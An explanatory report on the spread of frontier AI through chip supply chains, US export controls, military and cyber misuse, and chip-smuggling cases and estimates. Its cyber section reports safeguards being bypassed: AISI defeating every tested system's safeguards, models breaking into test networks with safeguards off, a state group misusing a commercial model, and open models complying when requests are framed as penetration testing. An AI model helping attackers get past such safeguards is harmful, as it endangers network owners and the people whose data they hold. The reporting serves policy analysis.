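# The spread of frontier AI through supply chains, and why it becomes harder to contain

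## What does frontier AI depend on, and how can it spread?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models. They can write text and software, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones, and the same skill often serves both. For example, a model that finds security holes for a bank's engineers can also find them for an intruder. Governments therefore worry about proliferation, the lawful or unlawful spread of an ability to actors who did not have it. Some attempt containment, which means measures to stop, slow or limit that spread.

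The best-known containment measures are American and mainly target China, so most of the literature is about the security of the United States and its allies. These measures apply mainly to chips because of how frontier models are made.

### From the chip machine to the paid account

An AI chip starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a scanner prints circuits using light of very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these scanners. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at this step and later ones with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and one with five equal sellers scores 2,000. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated above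 1,800. EUV scanners score 10,000, and chip-design software scores 2,030, with three firms holding 74 percent of the market.

A chip designer such as Nvidia sends its finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Taiwan's TSMC had 75 percent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (Lahiri, 2026). Samsung had about 6 percent and China's SMIC about 5. Those shares cover all kinds of chips. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 92 percent, but that figure comes from 2021 research and may well have changed. Spare capacity is scarce. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes TSMC's 3-nanometre and 4/5-nanometre lines, two of its most advanced generations, as fully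 booked.

The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three firms make essentially all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their market shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent for SK Hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for Micron, after rounding. SK Hynix had held 64 percent a year earlier. Market concentration on Akimitsu's index fell from about 4,800 to about 3,900 over that year, so the market has become more evenly split among the same three firms.

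Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one working part, and here TSMC has about 90 percent. The leading seller of the finished AI chips, Nvidia, has about 86 percent by the analyst estimates that Akimitsu uses. That last share probably leaves out, or counts at a low value, the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* credits Google alone with nearly 4 million H100-equivalents of its own TPU chips, something like a fifth of the world's AI computing power. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that serves as the usual unit of account.)

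Server makers mount the chips on boards, connect them with very fast networking and fill racks with them, and the racks go into data centres. A large data centre can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Most frontier developers own few of the chips they use and rent the rest.

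Training is the step that turns all this into a model. The chips run through an enormous body of data, adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time until the model predicts well. Those numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, supply the inputs for a rough bill. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, and in practice a training run gets perhaps 30 percent of that:

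2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 19 million chip-hours.

Training would take ten thousand H100s about 78 days and cost roughly $100 million, at an assumed rental price of $5.60 per GPU per hour. Newer frontier models need far more computing power.

After training, the developer usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they never receive the model itself. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Competition is much stronger at this end of the chain. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, the largest provider had 19 percent of usage in July 2026, and the index stood near 1,150. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of the activity there. Akimitsu warns that these figures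 cover one platform on one date, not all AI use.

### Why few suppliers make control possible

A government that wants to keep a technology from someone has to get every seller to refuse. If there are many sellers, one of them will take the order, but a sole seller's government can stop everything further down the chain. Price hardly matters here because, as Akimitsu points out, when an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, even a steep price rise barely changes the total. But a buyer who cannot get the input at all cannot make the product.

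Advocates of chip controls like to compare AI with nuclear technology. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, likens computing power to fissile material: both are the scarce physical input, and governments already control the nuclear one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and calls the AI supply chain the more concentrated of the two. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, he writes, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three. (The Group is a club of exporting states that coordinates its members' nuclear export rules.)

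Belfield's comparison between the AI and nuclear supply chains holds up if its claims are narrowed. His nuclear numbers, from a 2019 study by Doyle, count makers of dual-use goods, not sources of uranium or plutonium, so they do not show that AI chips are scarcer than fissile material. His later claim that "many" AI steps have a single company relies on a paper he co-wrote, Sastry and colleagues, where the wording is "some steps". Other steps have several suppliers. Five firms share 90 percent of the silicon wafer market, and another five share 70 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment as a whole. The argument still works if only one step has a single supplier, because a buyer depends on every step.

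Sastry and colleagues list three further properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted and their performance measured, and a chip's owner can stop others from using it. However, chips give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with the detectors that pick up nuclear material at ports.

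Concentration also makes the United States dependent on its allies. The critical companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Belfield notes that the controls need all of those governments to cooperate. China has its own chokepoint further up the chain, since it produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. It put gallium and germanium under export licensing in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. The concentration of suppliers may also not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Yoon et al., 2026) describes hardware controls as having a window of opportunity that lasts only as long as advanced chipmaking stays concentrated, which China is spending heavily to change.

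### How an export licence works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send a listed item or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls and publishes a list of controlled items with technical thresholds, which for AI chips are mostly measures of processing performance. Before shipping, an exporter must determine whether its product is on the list, which country it is going to, who will receive it and how they will use it. If a licence is required on those grounds, the exporter applies to BIS and names the buyer and the intended use.

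BIS consults other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. The regulations also set how strict the review is. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the sale unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. A change in review policy can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled chips.

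American export controls can also apply to sales by factories in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Taiwan with American software or machinery can need an American licence. The weak point is that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends heavily on what exporters know and disclose about their buyers.

Washington was already restricting the sale of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Controls on the AI chips themselves came later. These are the main steps before the further rule of November 2026:

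- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips going to China, and for equipment to make such chips there.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the thresholds, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese buyers that stayed under the old ones.
- December 2024: BIS adds HBM to the list and widens the foreign direct product rules.
- January 2025: BIS tells foundries to check their customers more carefully. In the same week the outgoing Biden administration issues the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which caps the computing power that most countries may import.
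- May 2025: the Trump administration scraps the Framework.
- January 2026: BIS moves applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the administration puts a 25 percent tariff on such chips.

American policy on export controls shifts back and forth, which hurts the countries whose cooperation the controls need. The Chatham House comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around it. It also rejects the premise that chips are a lasting chokepoint.

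### Chips move, weights copy

Chips, trained models, and the knowledge needed to build those models can all spread, each by different routes.

A chip can reach a new user through an ordinary sale or through diversion, in which someone passes a lawfully sold chip on to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. Users can also rent time on a chip in another country, which is called remote access. A model spreads when its developer publishes the weights, or when a hacker or disloyal employee steals them. Its abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its outputs. A paid account may be enough for this. Know-how spreads through published papers, conversations, and engineers who change jobs.

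Economists would call a chip a rival good, because while one company is using its computing power, nobody else can. If a thief takes the chip, the owner no longer has it, and a hacker who breaks into a data centre to use its chips loses access once the owner notices. Model weights can be copied like any other file, so a thief can take them while the owner keeps the original. Each further copy costs about as little as the first, and nobody can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method that soon spread around the world.

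The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails here. Someone who obtains a bomb design still needs enriched uranium, and the difficulty of getting it has stopped most who tried. Model weights are more like the enriched uranium, because they are the product of the 19 million chip-hours of training. Anyone who obtains the file skips the most expensive stage of the work and needs only enough hardware to run the model, which is far less than it took to train. Running it for millions of customers would still require a data centre.

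### Rival states and small groups

Who receives an ability matters as much as how it spreads, and discussions of AI proliferation often fail to distinguish two cases. In the first, a rival state catches up. It wants models as good as anyone's, year after year, and enough computing power to train the next one and to run them across its army and economy. That takes hundreds of thousands of chips, an order large enough for officials enforcing export controls to notice. The United States wrote its chip rules for this case.

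The second case is a criminal gang, a terrorist cell or a lone individual. Such people need only one copy of a model that is good enough for the harm they have in mind. They will not train a frontier model themselves, and they don't need to be ahead of anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that restricting computing power "substantially limits the capabilities of rogue actors". That is surely right about training, but much less convincing for a group that downloads or steals a finished model. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through chips, concede that such measures cannot reliably reach the modest hardware needed to run a few copies.

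The needs of states and small groups diverge as AI advances, because training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year while staying at the frontier gets more expensive. A state that cares about its relative position therefore keeps needing the newest chips. A small group needs only a certain absolute level of ability, which becomes cheaper to reach over time. State-backed development can also help small groups, since any group with an internet connection can download the weights that a state-backed company publishes.

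## Why would its spread threaten national security?

A rival state could use frontier AI to strengthen its military and intelligence services, and criminals or small states could use it to attack targets that are beyond them today. A third risk is that once a model leaves its developer, nobody can enforce its safeguards or see what people do with it, no matter who has it. Researchers know a good deal about Chinese military demand and cyber attacks, but much less about biological weapons.

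### Military and intelligence use

US officials worry mostly about China. The House Select Committee on China says in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that the Chinese government wants to control every layer of AI, partly to strengthen its military and partly to protect itself from foreign pressure. Much of the public evidence comes from notices inviting companies to bid for contracts with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

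*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to forecast unrest and political tension, help officers choose targets, find American ships and submarines, and make deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experimental. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system. They also note that the United States, Israel and Ukraine have AI systems for military decisions, so a Chinese planner could describe the same purchases as catching up.

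Intelligence agencies can use AI to read material quickly. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that the PLA had applied for patents on using generative AI to write reports from public sources and to process satellite images. The company thinks the PLA has very likely used both Chinese and foreign models for intelligence work, including Meta's and OpenAI's.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) can benefit from American technology by buying American-designed chips or by adopting models that Chinese companies trained on such chips, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025, a PLA unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that would connect to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". Two months later, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia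 H100 chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that call for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined purchases by universities and research institutes in Chinese government contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, often bought through unauthorised resellers. C4ADS (2026) reported in September that most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. It believes the true number of chips is higher because it counted only those named in the documents.

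The buyers in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) vary widely in their military ties. An institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology bought four A100s, an older restricted chip, for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two restricted chips and ten gaming cards to run a container terminal remotely, but C4ADS found no contract award. The university has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence company. Peking University's medical centre was buying networking equipment for medical AI, and C4ADS calls the university's defence ties indirect. Since the Chinese state runs most of the country's universities, a government tie alone is weak evidence of military use. But a stated civilian purpose doesn't rule out military use, because a chip used to analyse X-rays can also run targeting software.

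Other cases have a clearer military connection. The OECD's *Chinese Military-Linked Universities Acquire Restricted AI Servers Despite US Export Controls* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, lists Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing's aviation university among four buyers of servers with Nvidia A100 chips. For *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), published by the data company WireScreen, Costello examined more than 3,800 military and government records. About 500 of them involve military units trying to get the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the military's access.

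Records like these have serious limits. An invitation to bid shows that someone wanted chips but not that they arrived, and even a signed contract does not show how the buyer used them. Public notices also leave out classified purchases. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge how widely the PLA uses American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons, and many of the notices do require Chinese technology. Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, though it could not verify all of Jamestown's documents (printed in Taipei Times, 2025).

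The quantities C4ADS found are also tiny. Even if all 56 chips were H100s, they would need nearly 39 years to supply the 19 million chip-hours estimated earlier for training GPT-4. But a handful of chips is enough to run a finished model, so where the PLA gets its models matters more. McFaul and Bresnick argue that because the PLA adopts models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, slowing those companies will slow the PLA too. That is the better argument for broad chip controls, but it assumes that the PLA needs the newest models. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, which have about 70 billion and 32 billion weights and are small by frontier standards. Delaying newer frontier models would change little for work like that.

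### Cyber attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to break into. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a chain of 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all the steps.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole chain. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The conditions were easy because AISI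 had already given the models access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but on 1 December AISI announced that two had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

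The models had to form and test their own ideas about how to get in, and they built tools as they went. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work to reach. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

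The security company Irregular reached a more cautious result when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may differ because "hardened" meant something different in each test. Both suggest that the danger is greatest for ordinary, badly maintained networks, which are common.

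Attackers have already used AI outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of the work against about thirty targets. The group used a closed commercial model and connected it to custom software, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts from Anthropic's description. (RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

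ARTEX, a free tool that an anonymous programmer published in July 2026, lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, according to the FBI. It automates penetration testing, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It has no AI model of its own, so users connect one. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals were using it around the world, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. In one campaign, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

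A small group does not need the most capable model. Most of these attackers mainly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which the FBI describes as reasonably capable, cheap and without visible safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

Some of the reported damage is smaller than it sounds. Infosecurity Magazine says that one compromise opened the way into more than 2,250 customer organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the attackers tried to sign in to that many, which is not the same as breaching them. No one knows how many of the ARTEX attacks would have happened anyway with ordinary hacking tools.

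Public evidence about small states is scarcer. Any government can afford $168, and one that already employs a few competent hackers could use AI to run many more operations at once. This is an inference from the tests and the criminal cases, and researchers have not documented it well.

### Loss of safeguards and oversight

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers with a second program, and closing suspicious accounts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The safeguards are improving, though, and the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round them rose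 from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

Safeguards failed to stop the group behind the espionage campaign from getting a closed model to do most of its work. But the requests went through a company's servers, which gave the company a chance to notice the campaign and warn others. If the group had run the same model on its own machines, no developer would have seen the requests.

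Someone who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals, share copies and use the model in private. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The Zero Energy test was run with the safeguards switched off, so it was more like what a thief with a copy of the weights could do than like normal use of a paid account. The NCSC expects open-weight models with comparable cyber abilities during 2027.

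A developer's oversight protects people only if the developer wants to use it, and governments differ about what counts as misuse. C4ADS found that Minzu University, which specialises in China's ethnic minorities, had bought a facial recognition server for a "smart classroom". C4ADS objects to the purchase because the Chinese government has a record of using such technology against minorities. The people at risk are Chinese citizens, whose safety rarely comes up in arguments about American national security.

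### From ability to harm

Besides a capable model, an attacker needs a target, the right tools, usually some skill, and, for some kinds of attack, physical materials. The gap between ability and harm is probably widest in biology.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial of 153 people. Of those who had help from AI, 5.2 percent succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five. There was no sign that AI helped, but too few people succeeded to rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for much newer ones.

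The British government's December 2025 summary of AISI's work says that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. Both findings could be true, but a good score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that a novice could make a weapon. A model can explain a procedure very well and may get a beginner through one part of the work, but the beginner still has to do every other part by hand without ruining the sample.

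Cyber attacks differ from biological ones because the model can do much of the work itself. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI still sees barriers between its tests and real harm. An attacker has to get past the model's safeguards, find a way into the network, and evade its defenders or act faster than they do. RUSI adds that the operator's skill and the software around the model matter a great deal. But once one skilled person has put that software into a tool like ARTEX, thousands of unskilled people can copy it, whereas they can't copy the manual skill that biological work requires. AI therefore seems likely to help low-skilled attackers with computer crime sooner than with biology.

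Attackers also do not always need access to the weights. The group behind the espionage campaign needed only a commercial model, its own software and skilled people, so stricter protection of model weights would not have stopped it.

### Who loses when access narrows

The same skills help attackers and defenders. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for security flaws. The team found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. ARTEX's creator says it was meant to be a defensive tool, and took the original down in October after criminals adopted it, but others had already made copies.

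But wide access helps attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out and needs only one weakness, while a hospital has to find its weaknesses, test the repairs and install them without interrupting care. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix known flaws within hours, which many will struggle to do. RUSI warns that the argument over frontier models can distract from ordinary security work, such as improving login security and checking software suppliers. Haigh says that none of the NCSC's advice is new, but that it has become more urgent.

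Open-weight models have advantages over paid accounts. A bank or ministry can run one without sending its data to a foreign company, adapt it to its own needs and keep using it even if the developer later restricts access. That last advantage became important on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. RUSI concludes that even America's allies can lose a frontier model overnight.

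Poorer countries have the fewest alternatives, and RUSI expects restrictions to push them further towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore, though wealthy, already builds its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Restrictions that the United States adopts for its own security could therefore give China more influence over the technology other countries use.

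## How do restricted chips reach barred buyers?

The restricted Nvidia chips that C4ADS found in Chinese procurement records all left the lawful supply chain at some point. In most known cases, a company outside China orders servers as if for its own use, takes delivery and passes them on. Diversion is hard to spot because every step before the last looks like an ordinary sale.

### The Supermicro case

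Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

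Prosecutors describe the alleged route in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*:

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers in that company's name.
2. The defendants and the executives prepared false records showing that the company would use the servers itself, so that Supermicro would approve the sales.
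3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company.
4. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The Southeast Asian company in this case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a passage of the indictment alleging that most of them went to China and that the company could not have stored or used so many. Prosecutors put a figure only on the servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which they say were worth at least $510 million. News reports often confuse the $2.5 billion in purchases with the amount smuggled.

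The company was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer worldwide in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases, as Fortune (2026) reported from the indictment. Most of the $2.5 billion must have come later, and growth that fast should make a seller question where the machines are going.

Supermicro's compliance staff visited to check on the servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had prepared for such visits by filling storage sites with thousands of dummy servers that looked real but did not work. They later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies. Sun also lied to the Commerce officer about servers that were already in China, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in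 scheme to divert AI servers*.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, but his plea establishes only his own guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

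Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* goes beyond what prosecutors have said, describing the pass-through firm as a Thai company that delivered servers to Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving them and has not been charged.

### Other front companies

In a much smaller case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, have already pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors called Hao Global a shell company and traced more than $50 million in payments to companies and people with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The business had been inactive for ten years when Hsu began buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina. He sent the first shipment to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, with papers labeling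 it "Computer Servers". Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* puts the value of the chips he bought or tried to buy at $160.8 million and cites prosecutors' estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

A Taiwanese case shows how a front company can get past the chip designer as well as the server maker. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted eight people over 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer restricted chip. The buyer, a small Taiwanese firm, had declared that it would install the servers in a rented data centre in Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager knew the firm had no real lease and that the space was too small for the servers, but let Nvidia's inspectors believe everything was in order.

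Prosecutors say 74 of the servers left Taiwan. Sixteen went straight to China, fifty through Indonesia, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The scheme collapsed when customs officers asked for an export permit for the other 56 and a defendant tried to forge the paperwork. A manager at the data centre denies the charges and compares his role to a landlord's, according to UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*. Nvidia says its investigation found no sign that its employees knew of any diversion.

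Sellers sometimes stop front companies. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 two Americans and a Chinese national used fake Thai buyers to order 750 servers, most containing restricted chips, for $170 million. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

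Smugglers keep trying because the profits are large. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. At that markup, the $510 million of Supermicro servers would have sold for roughly $770 million to $1 billion.

The law also differs between countries. Selling these chips inside China is not a crime under Chinese law, so sellers can advertise openly. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. In Taiwan and Singapore, prosecutors focused on the lies told to suppliers. Taiwan charged its eight defendants with forgery and breach of trust, and Singapore charged three men with fraud in a separate $390 million case. China rejects the controls altogether, and its embassy in Washington accuses the United States of "overstretching the concept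 of national security".

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, is the largest suspected case in which nobody faces charges. The suspicion rests mainly on about 50,000 Nvidia chips that are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

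Those chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site missing from the catalogue. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. In December 2025 it said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it and found "no evidence of any violations", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies 'illegal transfer of AI chips' to China*. Nvidia said its own review also found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

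In November 2026, however, the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation. They also disclosed that Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. That listing is hard to reconcile with the clean result Nvidia announced six months later. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

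Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the two departments announced no charges. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case are a reason not to treat a passed inspection as proof of innocence, but they are not evidence that Megaspeed did the same thing.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Court cases reveal only detected smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smugglers sold the chips to many buyers, but if all 660,000 had been in one place, they could have supplied the 19 million chip-hours estimated earlier for GPT-4 in little more than a day.

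Epoch used two methods, which follow the same chips from opposite ends. The diversion method starts outside China, with the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch lowered that number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

The resale method starts with black-market sellers in China. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year, using figures from reporters who had interviewed them. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer.

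The two results should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful seller and reach a Chinese buyer. Epoch counts a chip as resold even when the buyer set up the front company itself. The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 and the resale method about 700,000. Epoch gives more weight to the diversion method, yet its combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the resale result. This happens because both methods allow a small chance of a very large total, and averaging two such lopsided distributions pulls the median up.

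The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears because they share some cases, and the Supermicro servers in the indictment may include some that reporters saw for sale in China. The ranges are also so wide that two quite different estimates would still overlap.

#### How much smuggling goes undetected?

The estimate of how many chips have been diverted depends mostly on the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Suppose investigators know of 100,000 diverted chips. The true total is 125,000 if they have detected 80 percent of the smuggling, but 1 million if they have detected only 10 percent.

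Epoch's range for the detection rate is 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote, with a median of about 25 percent in both. A simplified version of its calculation shows how much this matters. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoints gives about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the smaller cases add about 30,000. Epoch also treats reports as about 80 percent accurate:

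(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The total of 610,000 is close to the 530,000 from Epoch's full simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values. The last step raises the total from about 153,000 to 610,000, so three-quarters of it is smuggling that nobody has observed.

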